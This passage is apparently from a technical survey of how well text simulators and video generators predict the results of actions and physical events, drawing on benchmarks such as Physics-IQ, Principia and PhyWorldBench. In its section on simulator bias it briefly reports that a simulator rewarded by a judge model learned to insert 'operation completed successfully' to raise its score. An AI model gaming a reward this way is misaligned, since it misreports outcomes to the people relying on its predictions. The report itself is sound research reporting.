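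Because the rules of Diplomacy are exact, Ni and colleagues could also change one player's orders and compute what would have happened. When the new orders led to exactly the same board as the old ones, Qwen3-8B still predicted a difference in 59.6% of cases, or 29.4% when its input also included the other players' orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, prompted without fine-tuning and set to low reasoning effort, wrongly predicted a difference in 40.4% of cases with one player's orders and 83.3% with everyone's. A prediction that changes with the action is therefore weak evidence that the model can work out the action's effect. Ni and colleagues suggest that, when the other orders are missing, the model may fill in different moves for the other players each time.

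### Simulated software

Software is well suited to this kind of prediction because terminals and tools already produce text. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) at Alibaba trained models to simulate terminals, code repositories, search engines, software tools, websites, Android phones and desktop computers. For phones, websites and desktops, the models predict a text listing of what is on the screen.

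A judge model compared each prediction with the real output and scored it from 0 to 100. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model averaged 58.7, up from 54.7 before this training and just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. The smaller model gained more, from 47.7 to 56.4. Search was the hardest domain, with a best score of 37.8, because predicting search results requires information about what is on the web. Predictions scored best on format and internal consistency and worst on factual accuracy, so a simulated page can look right and still contain false information.

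Users can steer this simulator with written instructions. One instruction specifies a computer with 2 GB of free disk space, where a package must download completely and then fail to install. Another specifies that 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030, and the model writes search results and news articles to match. The evidence that such instructions work is mostly indirect. Agents that practised in the simulator without them got no better at using real software tools (31.5% on one test, compared with 32.4% before practice). Agents that practised with instructions describing the software's hidden state and requesting particular errors reached 36.1%. The instructions made the practice more useful, but these scores don't measure how often the simulator followed them.

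*MLE-World* (2026) simulates a narrower kind of event, the running of a machine-learning program. The model predicts the terminal output and validation score from the program, the installed packages, a summary of the data and a time limit. Before writing any output, the model must state whether the program will crash and, if so, with what type of error.

### What a description leaves out

Text can leave out details that a picture has to show. When someone scrolls through a news app, a model can write "more articles appear" without inventing the headlines and pictures on the next screen. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2025), in *MobileWorldBench*, express this by splitting the prediction into two parts:

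p(X′ | X, a) = Σ p(X′ | z, X) · p(z | X, a)

Here X is the current screen, a is the action, X′ is the next screen and z is a description of what changes. The sum runs over all possible descriptions. A text simulator only has to supply the last factor, the probability of each description given the screen and the action. It can skip the other factor, which turns a description into a picture.

One test used 1,787 yes-or-no questions about the phone screen that would follow an action. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79.1% correctly and people 84.4%. Fine-tuning on recorded phone use raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 67.3% to 71.4%. When the models had to describe the next screen freely, all the untuned ones scored about the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost its lead because it added details that turned out to be wrong, and any model runs this risk when it adds detail.

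The formula also assumes that, once the description is known, the action provides no further information about the next screen. That is reasonable for a tap on a button, but not for a robot if the description says only that the gripper closes on the cup. Whether the cup slips depends on exactly where the fingers touch it and how hard they press, and those details are in the motor commands but not in the description.

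Text games avoid the problem because they have no near misses. In ALFWorld, the command to take a mug either works or does nothing, and the mug never slips. This makes a text simulator easier to control, since changing one word of the command can select a different rule while few other details have to change. But a simulator whose descriptions contain no positions cannot predict what happens if a robot arm reaches two centimetres too far to the left. Adding the positions as numbers would require the kind of arithmetic that GPT-4 got wrong in 2024.

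### Do text simulators lean towards success?

Video models can show a robot lifting a milk carton even when the prompt says the lift fails, as in one case from *MiraBench* (2026). Chen and Chen measured a similar error in text in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026). At each of 1,590 decision points in the game ALFWorld, they gave a model four candidate actions, one of which was impossible, such as taking an object from a place the agent had already left. The game responds to an impossible action with "Nothing happens," and the prompt included this message as an example of a possible answer.

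| Model | Impossible actions predicted to work | After a check of the preconditions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 32% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 27% | 3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25% | 11% |

The right-hand column shows results when the model first had to state whether the action's preconditions held, for example whether the agent was holding the object it was about to move. In other cases, the check made Llama predict failure too often, and it did so for a quarter of the actions that would have worked. These are fairly small models, and the two larger ones answered without extended reasoning, so the strongest current models may do better.

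In one case, the agent was at a garbage can and had just seen the CD it needed. It correctly rated taking the CD as the best action, at 7.34 out of 9. Llama then predicted that going to the garbage can, where the agent already was, would reveal the CD. This prediction raised the rating of the useless move from 6.82 to 7.47, so the agent chose it. With the true response in place of Llama's prediction, the move's rating fell to 5.04.

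Across all decisions, the true responses raised the share of correct choices by 8 to 11 points, while the models' own predictions made almost no difference. But over whole games, Qwen's predictions raised its success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, even though about two thirds of the objects it predicted were not there. Notes that only repeated what the agent had already seen produced two thirds of that gain. A simulator can therefore help an agent without being accurate, so an agent's better performance is poor evidence that the predictions are right.

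Training on real transitions, including failures, seems to remove much of this bias. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen simulator on data that included failed attempts. Agents succeeded in 58.2% of ALFWorld tasks inside this simulator and in 59.2% when the same actions were replayed in the real game. Average success rates inside the simulator and on replay were also close in SciWorld and WebShop. In TextWorld, however, agents succeeded in 99.9% of tasks inside the simulator and 91.6% on replay. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest agent, fell from 100% to 69.4% there.

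Some kinds of training can bias a simulator towards predicting success. When the Qwen Team used a judge model's scores to reward its simulator, the simulator began to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully" into its predictions because they raised the score. The team reduced the problem by checking some predictions with fixed rules and tightening the judge's instructions.

A simulator can also overestimate the gain from planning. In Diplomacy, Ni and colleagues had an agent compare up to ten sets of orders and choose the one with the best predicted result. When the simulator didn't have the other players' orders, the predicted gain grew with the number of options, but the real gain hardly did. This can happen even if the simulator's predictions are too low as often as they are too high, because the option with the highest prediction is likely to be one it overestimated.

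## Video generators asked to continue a real physical experiment

Researchers can film a real row of dominoes falling, show a video generator the start of the recording and compare its continuation with what happened. No program computes the exact result, as one does in a text game, so the recording serves as the reference. The first frame shows which objects are there and where they stand, so the generator doesn't have to work out the scene from a description. If the continuation is wrong, the fault should therefore lie in how the model predicts motion rather than how it reads a prompt. This reasoning works only if the picture and the caption determine what happens next, and in the best-known benchmark they often did not.

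### The Physics-IQ benchmark

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues built the Physics-IQ benchmark from 66 experiments with solid objects, fluids, light, heat and magnets. They ran each experiment twice and filmed it from three angles, which gave 396 videos of eight seconds each. In one experiment, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes, so only the dominoes on one side of it should fall. In another, a kettlebell drops onto a pillow.

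The model gets the first three seconds of the video and generates the next five. Many models accept only one image, so they get the last frame of the three seconds. For the dominoes, this frame shows the first domino tipping but not yet touching the second. Models that accept text also get a caption that describes the scene without revealing the result.

To score a continuation, a program marks the pixels that change from frame to frame in the generated video and in the real one. Three of the four measures calculate how much these marks overlap, which is the number of pixels marked in both videos divided by the number marked in either. If a real ball and a generated ball each cross 1,000 pixels, but only 500 of those pixels are the same, the overlap is 500/1,500, or 0.33. The first measure compares where things move, the second where and when they move, and the third where and how much they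 move. The fourth measure compares the two videos' colours pixel by pixel.

Real experiments never repeat exactly, so even a perfect model would not reach an overlap of 1. Two takes of the same experiment had an average overlap of 0.678 for where things moved, and 0.535 when the timing also had to match. Motamed and colleagues use the overlap between real takes as the ceiling, so a second real take would score 100.

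The first models tested scored far below that. The best, VideoPoet, scored 29.5 when given several frames and 20.3 when given only one. A still picture cannot show how fast anything is moving, which probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI's original Sora came last, at 10.0. The preprint, *Do generative video models learn physical principles from watching videos?* (2025), gives the best score as 24.1, so figures from the two versions should not be mixed.

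Some of the predictions were good. VideoPoet correctly showed a brush smearing paint across glass, but it failed to show a ball dropping into a crate. When Runway Gen 3 had to show a burning match entering water, a candle appeared from nowhere and lit up. In early trials, Lumiere turned a red pool table green as soon as it began generating frames, although the table was plainly red in the first frame it was given. A model's prior can therefore outweigh its conditioning even when the conditioning is an image.

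### Realistic video and correct physics

Motamed and colleagues also measured how real the clips looked. They showed Gemini 1.5 Pro a real video and a generated one of the same experiment and asked which was generated. Gemini correctly identified Sora's clips 55.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, and the other models' clips 75% to 87% of the time. By this measure Sora's videos were the most realistic, but Sora had the worst physics score.

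Across all eight model versions, realism and physics had no significant correlation (r = −0.46, p = 0.25), but eight data points are too few to rule out a moderate link in either direction. Sora came last partly because it often inserted cuts, although the prompt asked for a static shot. A cut changes pixels all over the picture, and the benchmark counts this as motion in the wrong place, even if every object in the clip moves correctly.

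People's judgments broadly agreed with the Physics-IQ scores. Across 25 experiments, they almost always found the real video more plausible than a model's, and no model beat the real video in more than two. When they compared two models, they preferred the one with the higher score in three of four pairings.

### What the 2026 audit changed

Developers now report Physics-IQ results for new models, and some teams tune their systems to raise their scores. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the 198 test videos and found a problem in more than half.

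The captions for 69 videos were unclear. Rädsch and colleagues wanted a person who reads the caption and sees the first frame to be able to predict the result, without the caption giving it away. Some captions failed this test because they were false, and others because they left out something essential. In one experiment, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck, but neither the caption nor the first frame showed how fast the ball was moving. One model made the ball stop before it reached the duck, which is a reasonable prediction for a slow ball.

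The other common problem, in 59 videos, was motion unrelated to the experiment. When a mechanical grabber lets go of an object and moves away, the program marks the grabber's pixels too, and a model loses points for not predicting them. Rädsch and colleagues froze those parts of the picture. They also rewrote all the captions in the style each model's developer recommends and clearly asked for a fixed camera. They avoided negations such as "no camera movement" because models often handle them badly.

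Their last change was to the formula, which now scores each video separately and caps every measure at its ceiling. The original formula adds up the overlaps before dividing. Suppose two real takes overlap by 0.9 in one experiment and by 0.3 in another, and a model's overlaps are 0.45 and 0.3. The original formula gives 0.75/1.2, or 62.5%, because the more repeatable experiment counts three times as much. Scored separately, the model reaches 50% of the ceiling in the first experiment and 100% in the second, an average of 75%. The new formula raised all the scores without changing the ranking.

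The table shows the combined effect on six newer models. The two sets of scores use different formulas, so the ranks are easier to compare than the numbers.

| Model | Original score | Rank | Verified score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 1 | 32.2 | 3 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 2 | 34.8 | 1 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 3 | 33.4 | 2 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 4 | 25.3 | 6 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 5 | 29.1 | 4 |
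| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 6 | 26.5 | 5 |

Four of the 15 pairs of models changed order. Wan 2.2 lost its lead partly because removing the irrelevant motion lowered its score the most, so some of its original score had come from matching the motion of things like grabbers. Sora 2 gained the most from the new captions. Under the original formula, the new captions alone raised its score from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because they stopped the camera from moving.

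Half of Sora 2's improved score therefore came from fixing problems unrelated to physics. But even with better captions and cleaner videos, all six models scored between 25 and 35 out of 100, so unclear conditions explain only part of the failure. The ceiling does not remove every unfair penalty. If a ball bounced right in both real takes, a generated video in which it bounces left would be marked wrong, even though it may obey physics.

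Scores also depend on when the model is tested. In October 2025, shortly after its release, Sora 2 scored 42.8 with the original captions. Its score had fallen to 13.5 by December and was 12.7 in April 2026. Rädsch and colleagues ran extra tests to confirm the drop but do not explain it. A company can change a model without changing its name, so anyone who relies on the model for predictions would have to keep retesting it.

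When the audit appeared in June 2026, the highest score on the original benchmark was 62.6, more than twice VideoPoet's score but well below that of a second real take. The system that reached 62.6 uses a latent world model to steer a video generator while it runs.

### Comparing two objects in one clip

Physics-IQ compares a generated video with a recording of the real experiment, but a physically correct video can differ from the recording. Another approach is to check whether the motion obeys a physical law. This is difficult because a generated video has no definite scale or frame rate, so a ball that seems to fall too slowly might be larger and further away than it looks.

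Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid this by putting two objects in the same clip and comparing their motions. Their benchmark has 529 scenes covering eight kinds of motion, including falling, sliding, rolling, bouncing and swinging. Each model gets the first frame and a description of the experiment. For two falling balls, the law is

h₁/h₂ = (t₁/t₂)²

where h is the height of the drop and t is the time it takes. A ball dropped from four times the height should take twice as long to land, whatever the scale of the picture or the speed of the film. The score compares the two sides of the equation, here called A and B:

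S = 1 − |A − B| / (|A| + |B|)

If the higher ball takes twice as long to land as the lower one, both sides equal 4 and the score is 1. If it takes 1.5 times as long, the right side is 2.25 and the score is 1 − 1.75/6.25 = 0.72. If both balls land together, the right side is 1 and the score is 0.40. A clip scores 0 if the objects do not move in roughly the right direction.

The table gives the overall results and those for three of the eight tests. In the friction test, two blocks of different mass slide down matching ramps and should reach the bottom at the same time. In the momentum test, two balls roll into blocks, and one block should travel further than the other.

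| Model | Falling | Friction | Momentum | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2, 14B | 0.540 | 0.709 | 0.017 | 0.419 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 0.295 | 0.852 | 0.054 | 0.409 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.524 | 0.387 | 0.000 | 0.379 |
| Wan 2.2, 5B | 0.220 | 0.307 | 0.067 | 0.205 |
| Cosmos 2.5, 14B | 0.365 | 0.319 | 0.015 | 0.199 |
| Cosmos 2.5, 2B | 0.378 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 0.148 |

All six models score below 0.42 on the physics tests but around 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality. The smallest Cosmos model's videos look about as good as those from Wan's 14-billion-parameter model, but its physics score is about a third as high. Real recordings score between 0.88 and 1.00 on the same physics tests, so measurement error cannot explain the models' low scores.

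Some of the higher scores may overstate the models' grasp of physics. A model that always moves two similar objects in the same way would pass the friction test without having learned about friction. It would also score about 0.93 on the rolling test, in which a solid cylinder should beat a hollow one by a small margin, because both cylinders would arrive together. The top two models did best on these two tests and much worse on the falling test, where the right answer requires the objects to move differently.

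The momentum test only checks which block travels further, so a guess would be right about half the time. Scores below 0.08 suggest a more basic failure in most clips, where either the blocks moved equally far or the collision went wrong altogether. In one Veo clip, both blocks travelled the same distance, and in some Cosmos clips the balls jumped on top of the blocks.

The starting pictures may have made the task harder. Thozhiyoor and colleagues edited out the experimenter and the release mechanisms, which can leave two balls in mid-air with nothing holding them. Few real videos start like that, and in one Cosmos clip both balls stayed in mid-air.

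The larger version scored higher overall in both model families that Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested, and Wan's score doubled. The gains were uneven, and the larger Cosmos model did worse than the smaller one on bouncing balls. Even so, these results are more encouraging than the team's conclusion that making a model larger does not improve its physics.

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) covers other kinds of physics, with 40 tasks that include reflection, refraction, fluids and magnetism. It measures positions and angles in the generated videos. Across eight models, these measurements did not always obey the relevant law, even when the video was smooth and coherent.

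### Familiar cases, new combinations and new values

None of these benchmarks can show why a model fails, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the large generators were trained on. A model might have learned a physical law imperfectly, or it might be imitating similar training videos without having learned any law. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) distinguished between these possibilities by training their own models on simulated videos of simple coloured shapes.

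The first set of videos showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in a curve. The model received three frames, enough to work out each ball's speed, and generated the rest. There was no caption, and the frames completely determined the outcome, so a wrong speed in the output could only come from the model's prediction of the motion.

A model with 310 million parameters, trained on three million videos of steady motion, made nearly perfect predictions for sizes and speeds within the range of its training videos. Its average speed error was 0.012, compared with 0.010 for the measuring program alone. For sizes and speeds outside that range, its error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three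 million. A larger model did no better.

Kang and colleagues found that their models copied the most similar training videos instead of learning the simple law that a ball in steady motion keeps the same speed, which would have let them handle new speeds. A model that had only seen fast balls, moving in both directions, could make a slow ball turn round and go back. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model shown a red square turned it into a ball. When the input resembled different training examples in different ways, colour had the most influence on what the model copied, followed by size, speed and shape.

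The models did much better with new combinations of familiar objects. In a second set of videos, a red ball shared the scene with four objects chosen from eight types, such as bars, jars and sticks. Of the 70 possible combinations, the researchers kept ten for testing. People judged 67% of the test videos physically abnormal when the training set covered six combinations, and 10% when it covered 60 combinations and had ten times as many videos.

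Given these two results, a video model used as an oracle may give a good answer to a question that recombines familiar parts, if its training data are broad enough. But when a question involves a value beyond anything in the data, the model may produce an equally clean-looking video that shows the outcome of a more ordinary case. Kang and colleagues' models were small, with at most 456 million parameters, and were trained only on these shapes. Today's generators are trained on far more varied motion, so fewer questions fall outside their range, but the experiment gives no reason to think that they answer those questions well.

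*Apple-π* (2026) shows that current models generally did worse when a scene involved several physical laws in sequence than when it involved only one. If a ball rolls off a table and then hits a block, any error in its speed at the edge also affects the collision. The models also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones governed by the same laws.

### The same question with explicit actions

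In *ACWM-Phys*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended this comparison to action-conditioned world models. They built eight simulated environments and trained a separate model of about 200 million parameters on each, using 1,000 to 2,000 recorded runs. Each model generates the whole video from the first frame and the full list of actions, such as the movements of a pusher or the angles of a robot's joints.

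The table compares cases like those in training with cases that differ in one planned way. The error is the squared difference between the generated and correct pixels, multiplied by 1,000 and weighted towards the parts of the picture that should move.

| Environment | What is new | Error, familiar cases | Error, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing cubes | position and number of cubes | 11.4 | 7.5 |
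| Stacking cubes | direction of the target | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| Pushing a rope | longer rope | 2.6 | 12.9 |
| Moving a cloth | size of the cloth | 63.7 | 93.7 |
| Pushing sand | amount and layout of sand | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Pouring water | amount of water | 11.8 | 14.2 |
| Seven-joint robot arm | wider range of movement | 13.5 | 53.8 |
| Two-joint arm | goals in the corners | 5.6 | 8.9 |

Errors rose in seven of the eight environments, but by very different amounts. The error quadrupled for the seven-joint arm and grew fivefold, from a low level, for the rope. It did not rise for pushing cubes. Xue and colleagues attribute these differences to task complexity, saying that models cope with a few rigid objects and simple controls but struggle with cloth or many joints at once.

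Increasing model size from 200 million to 800 million parameters cut the ordinary pixel error for the seven-joint arm by 19% in familiar cases and by 32% in new ones. These new cases are milder than those tested by Kang and colleagues, whose findings the improvement seems to contradict. The arm's joints move over a wider range than in training, but much of that range is still familiar.

Part of the arm's error came from how the actions were fed into the model and had little to do with physics. Xue and colleagues normally feed in actions by rescaling the features inside each block of the network. When they used cross-attention instead, the arm's pixel error halved in familiar cases and fell by 30% in new ones. The scene and the actions were the same, so the first model must have been using the actions poorly. A model can therefore make a wrong prediction even when the start and the actions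 it is given are exact. For simpler actions made up of only two numbers, cross-attention brought no improvement. Rescaling had done better than cross-attention in Chen and colleagues' comparison of nine routes, so the best choice probably depends on the task and the model.

The water experiment shows the opposite failure. The generated arm followed its commands closely and tilted the cup at the right time, but when the cup held an unfamiliar amount of water, some of the water occasionally vanished. Piles of sand shrank in the same way, and cubes sometimes disappeared. A video in which the arm moved correctly could therefore still be wrong about whether the glass would overflow.

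## Video generators asked for impossible or unlikely events

To follow a prompt for wine that falls upwards, a video generator has to produce something that its prior makes very unlikely. No recording of a real event exists to compare the result with, so these tests measure prompt adherence. A clip passes if it shows the event that the prompt describes.

### Impossible prompts in PhyWorldBench

*PhyWorldBench* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,050 prompts about physical events. Its Anti-Physics category has 105 prompts for events that break the laws of physics. These cover defiance of gravity, perpetual motion, objects that pass through each other, altered time and endless duplication. One prompt asks for a glass of wine on a table, with gravity reversed for the wine.

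Three crowd workers answered yes-or-no questions about each clip from the 12 generators tested. The first check is whether the right objects and event appear. The second is whether the clip shows every physical effect on a list written for that prompt. The first check is easier to interpret for impossible prompts, because the list is meant to contain what would happen in the real world, and it is unclear how that applies to wine with reversed gravity. The table compares the impossible prompts with the benchmark's prompts on basic physics, such as motion, fluids and light.

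| Model | Shows the event, ordinary | Shows the event, impossible | Passes both checks, ordinary | Passes both checks, impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pika 2.0 | 58.7% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 1.1% |
| Luma | 46.4% | 5.6% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Sora-Turbo | 43.8% | 13.6% | 24.6% | 3.9% |
| Kling 1.6 | 41.7% | 12.5% | 23.5% | 4.2% |
| Wanx 2.1 | 38.9% | 8.2% | 22.0% | 1.1% |
| Average of all 12 | 38.4% | 9.7% | 19.7% | 1.7% |

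Kling's 4.2% is the best result in the last column, but it comes from about four clips, so the ranking in that column means little. The overall drop is much too large to be due to chance. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Many of the failed clips look normal. When prompted for a train hanging upside down from its tracks, Open-Sora showed the train upright. CogVideoX showed ordinary rain when prompted for raindrops returning to the clouds, and LTX-Video put a rider on a bicycle that was supposed to pedal itself. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models often produce a more plausible scene instead of a failed attempt at the requested one.

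The wine example is harder to interpret. The model produced a still image of the glass, which fits the prior that wine in a glass normally stays put, but generators also freeze on ordinary requests. In a sample of 50 failed clips per model from the whole benchmark, 34% of Pika's failures replaced the expected motion with a nearly static scene, compared with 4% for Open-Sora and LTX-Video. The better generators froze more often. The still glass could therefore come from a strong prior about gravity or from a general tendency to leave out difficult motion.

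### Unlikely scenes and impossible motion

*BRITE* (Tilak, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested five video generators on events that break physical laws and events that are possible but very unlikely. It used 100 prompts, 25 in each of four categories. Language models drafted the prompts and the questions about them, and people removed the unclear ones. Two annotators answered the questions for one clip per prompt from each generator.

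| Category | Example | Average score | Clips that did better on subject than on action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | a patient diagnoses a doctor | 79% | 34% |
| Biological | a cat barks at a mailman | 75% | 62% |
| Physical | a person jumps off a cliff and floats upwards | 73% | 77% |
| Temporal | a shattered glass reassembles itself | 65% | 85% |

The score is the share of questions for which the clip matched the prompt. The last column counts clips that did better on questions about who or what appears than on questions about what happens. The social scenes were easiest, probably because they need only familiar people making familiar movements in swapped roles. A glass that reassembles itself, by contrast, needs an unusual sequence of motion. Across all categories, the generators averaged 90% on subjects and 94% on settings, but only 59% on actions. Generators that produce sound averaged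 61% on the right sound and 47% on its timing.

Runway Gen-4.5 had the best overall score, 84%, ahead of Sora 2 at 77% and Veo 3.1 at 76%. This lead is probably misleading because Runway's clips were silent, so it was not scored on the sound questions that lowered the other models' scores. On actions, Sora 2 scored higher than Runway (65% to 61%).

BRITE has no ordinary prompts, so it can't measure how much worse generators do on unusual ones. Some of its difficult actions may also be difficult in ordinary scenes. In a side experiment, Gu and colleagues compared 20 prompts for abrupt events, such as collisions and breakages, with 20 gentler versions. The 12 generators showed the right change in 22% of the abrupt cases and 42% of the gentle ones. In one clip, a glass fell off a table and stayed intact. Regardless of its prior, a generator that can't show a glass breaking has little chance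 of showing the same event in reverse.

### A feather that falls faster than a bowling ball

Tilak and colleagues instructed language models to write prompts, using a feather that falls faster than a bowling ball as one example of a physically implausible event. Suppose a generator given this prompt shows the bowling ball landing first. Questions in the style of BRITE might ask whether the clip shows a feather, whether it shows a bowling ball, whether both fall, whether the setting makes sense and whether the feather lands first. The clip would pass four of the five and score 80%, despite failing the only question about the implausible event. It would score zero under PhyWorldBench's all-or-nothing rule. This difference in scoring is one reason BRITE's scores are so much higher. The others are that BRITE tested newer models and gives unclear clips the benefit of the doubt.

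A generator's failure to show a feather falling faster than a stone may not come from a strong prior for real physics. PhyWorldBench includes nearly the same scene with the ordinary outcome, in which a stone falls much faster than a feather, and all 12 generators got it wrong. Kling 1.6 made the two fall at the same speed. If it did that again when the prompt asked for the feather to fall faster, it would fail the impossible request without having shown real physics in either case.

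### Sounds that don't match the picture

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?*, tested generators that produce video and sound together. They wrote 268 ordinary prompts and 53 impossible ones. In one impossible scene, a cat opens its mouth and a perfectly synchronised dog bark comes out. In another, thunder comes before lightning.

Three annotators judged each eight-second clip against a list of statements written for its prompt. A clip passed on physics only if it satisfied every statement about the picture, the sound and the match between them. For the impossible prompts, the statements describe the requested violation, so a high score means the generator followed the instruction. This scoring avoids the ambiguity in PhyWorldBench's second check.

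The table shows the share of clips from the three commercial generators that passed the physics evaluation. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools for measuring sound, produced the results in the last two columns.

| Model | Ordinary, people | Impossible, people | Ordinary, judge model | Impossible, judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 66.0% | 20.8% | 20.1% | 13.2% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 34.3% | 18.9% | 20.1% | 3.8% |
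| Veo 3.1 | 21.6% | 11.3% | 16.4% | 7.5% |

By the human ratings, Seedance followed impossible instructions in 11 of the 53 clips, compared with 10 for Kling and 6 for Veo. It still had the largest drop from its ordinary score, 69%, compared with 45% for Kling and 48% for Veo, because its ordinary score was the highest. The size of the drop doesn't show how well a generator follows impossible instructions, since one that scored 10% on both sets would have no drop despite doing badly on both.

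The judge model's ratings give a different order, with Seedance losing 34% of its ordinary score, Veo 54% and Kling 81%. Tilak and colleagues avoided judge models because they expected them to report plausible events that the clips don't show. Cui and colleagues' judge instead rejected many clips that people accepted, on both ordinary and impossible prompts. It ranks the generators on ordinary prompts much as people do, but that does not make it reliable for comparing how much their scores drop.

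The two sets of prompts also describe different scenes, so part of the drop could come from differences in how hard the scenes are to generate. PhyWorldBench has the same weakness.

### Two explanations for one low score

Cui and colleagues explain the low scores differently for different models. They say Seedance has a strong physical prior and can't follow an instruction to override it, while Kling and Veo have weaker priors but also fail to follow the instruction.

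The evidence for Seedance includes three clips. One prompt asks for a ball that bounces on a dry gym floor with the sound of a splash. Seedance produced the splash but covered the floor with a thin layer of water, which would explain the sound. Another prompt asks for a voice that becomes quieter and more muffled when the speaker holds a microphone close, and Seedance added the pops and breath sounds of a real microphone. The third asks for a voice that becomes clearer inside a closed helmet, but Seedance made it muffled. The wet floor is a sensible guess if the splash is treated as evidence about the floor, but it is wrong here because the user specified a dry floor.

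Three clips can show that this happens, but neither they nor the overall score can show how often. Suppose two generators each make the feather land first in one clip out of six and the ball land first in the rest.

- Without the instruction, generator A's odds of showing the feather first are 1 to 100. The instruction makes that outcome 20 times as likely relative to the other, so the odds become 1 to 5.
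- Generator B's odds are 1 to 5 without the instruction, and the instruction has no effect.

A and B both score 17%, but the instruction raises A's rate from 1% and leaves B's unchanged, so A is much more controllable. A fits Cui and colleagues' account of Seedance, and B is an extreme version of their account of Kling and Veo.

The way to tell them apart is to run the same scene with and without the instruction, several times each. It would also help to record what each failed clip shows, since a clip in which the ball lands first suggests a different problem from one in which both objects hang in the air. Four prompts would do most of the work for the feather:

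| Prompt | Strong prior, good at ordinary instructions | Weak prior, poor at instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A feather and a bowling ball drop from the same height | ball lands first | no consistent order |
| The same, and the ball lands first | ball lands first | no consistent order |
| The same, and the feather lands first | ball usually lands first | no consistent order |
| A red ball and a blue ball drop, and the red one lands first | red ball lands first | no consistent order |

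The last prompt specifies a landing order that is physically possible, since someone could drop the red ball earlier. It tests whether the generator can follow an instruction about order at all.

Cui and colleagues ran part of this control. They took 195 of their ordinary prompts, removed the sentence that stated the physical outcome and generated the clips again with Seedance. One new prompt, for example, described someone putting a ringing alarm clock in a foam-lined box and closing the lid, but left out that the ringing becomes quieter. The physics pass rate was 62.6% with the outcome stated and 59.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Seedance therefore usually produces the right outcome even when the prompt omits it, which supports the claim that it has a strong physical prior. In PhyWorldBench, stating the physical effects raised the physics scores of all seven open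 models tested, with CogVideoX-1.5 rising from 12.3% to 17.7%. One would expect this from models with weaker priors, although PhyWorldBench used different prompts and scoring.

The explanation for the difference between the models is plausible but unproven, because the removal test covered only Seedance and only ordinary prompts. The same test would need to be run on Kling and Veo, and on the impossible scenes with the violation removed.

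### Does realistic physics make impossible requests harder?

Developers want generators to obey physics more closely, partly so that they can serve as simulators, but this could make impossible requests harder to fulfil. If extra training raised generator A's odds against the feather from 100:1 to 1,000:1, and the instruction still improved the feather's odds by a factor of 20, the success rate would fall from 17% to 2%. Most everyday predictions would improve, and only unusual requests would show the loss.

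A stronger prior doesn't have to have this effect. Training on accurately captioned animation and special effects, for instance, could also teach the generator to give more weight to the instruction. An ideal predictor would show normal gravity by default and reversed gravity on request.

So far, there is little evidence of a trade-off between realistic physics and following impossible prompts. Seedance had by far the best physics of the three commercial generators and also passed slightly more of the impossible prompts. In PhyWorldBench, Pika was the best model overall and showed the requested impossible event most often, although almost none of its clips for these prompts passed both checks. Comparisons between model sizes provide little evidence either. The 14-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Cosmos did slightly better than the 7-billion version on basic physics (21.2% of clips passed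 both checks, compared with 20.1%), and both scored 2.0% on impossible prompts. A larger CogVideoX model also did better than a smaller one on basic physics, but it scored zero on impossible prompts, compared with 1.0% for the smaller model, a difference of about one clip.

Comparisons between different generators can't settle the question, because a generator with better physics may also have been better trained to follow prompts. None of these three studies ran a proper test, which would involve training a copy of one generator on physics and comparing it with the original on matched ordinary and impossible prompts.

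Impossible prompts are weak evidence of whether a video model has learned physical laws or only copies patterns from its training data, although Gu and colleagues hoped they would show this. A model might generate a glass reassembling itself because its training data included footage played backwards, and a model that has learned gravity very well might fail to reverse it for that reason.

### Descriptions of bad physics as something to avoid

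Some methods make a generator's videos more realistic by giving it a description of events that violate physics. They build on classifier-free guidance to steer the video away from that description, which is called a negative prompt.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Physical Plausibility in Video Generation by Reasoning the Implausibility*, had a language model work out what should happen in a scene and then describe a version that breaks the relevant law. For water vapour meeting cool glass, the negative prompt says that droplets cover the glass from the start, with no gradual condensation. At each denoising step, the generator makes one prediction from the user's prompt, ε₊, and one from the negative prompt, ε₋. The method then uses

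ε₊ + λ · (ε₊ − ε₋) / ‖ε₊ − ε₋‖

where λ sets the strength of the push. Dividing by the length of the difference keeps the push equally strong at every step. Without this, it would be weakest at the start, when the two predictions are nearly the same but the layout of the scene is already forming. The method also denoises two separate clips, one for each prompt, so that the prediction of the bad version does not start from a clip that the user's prompt has already shaped.

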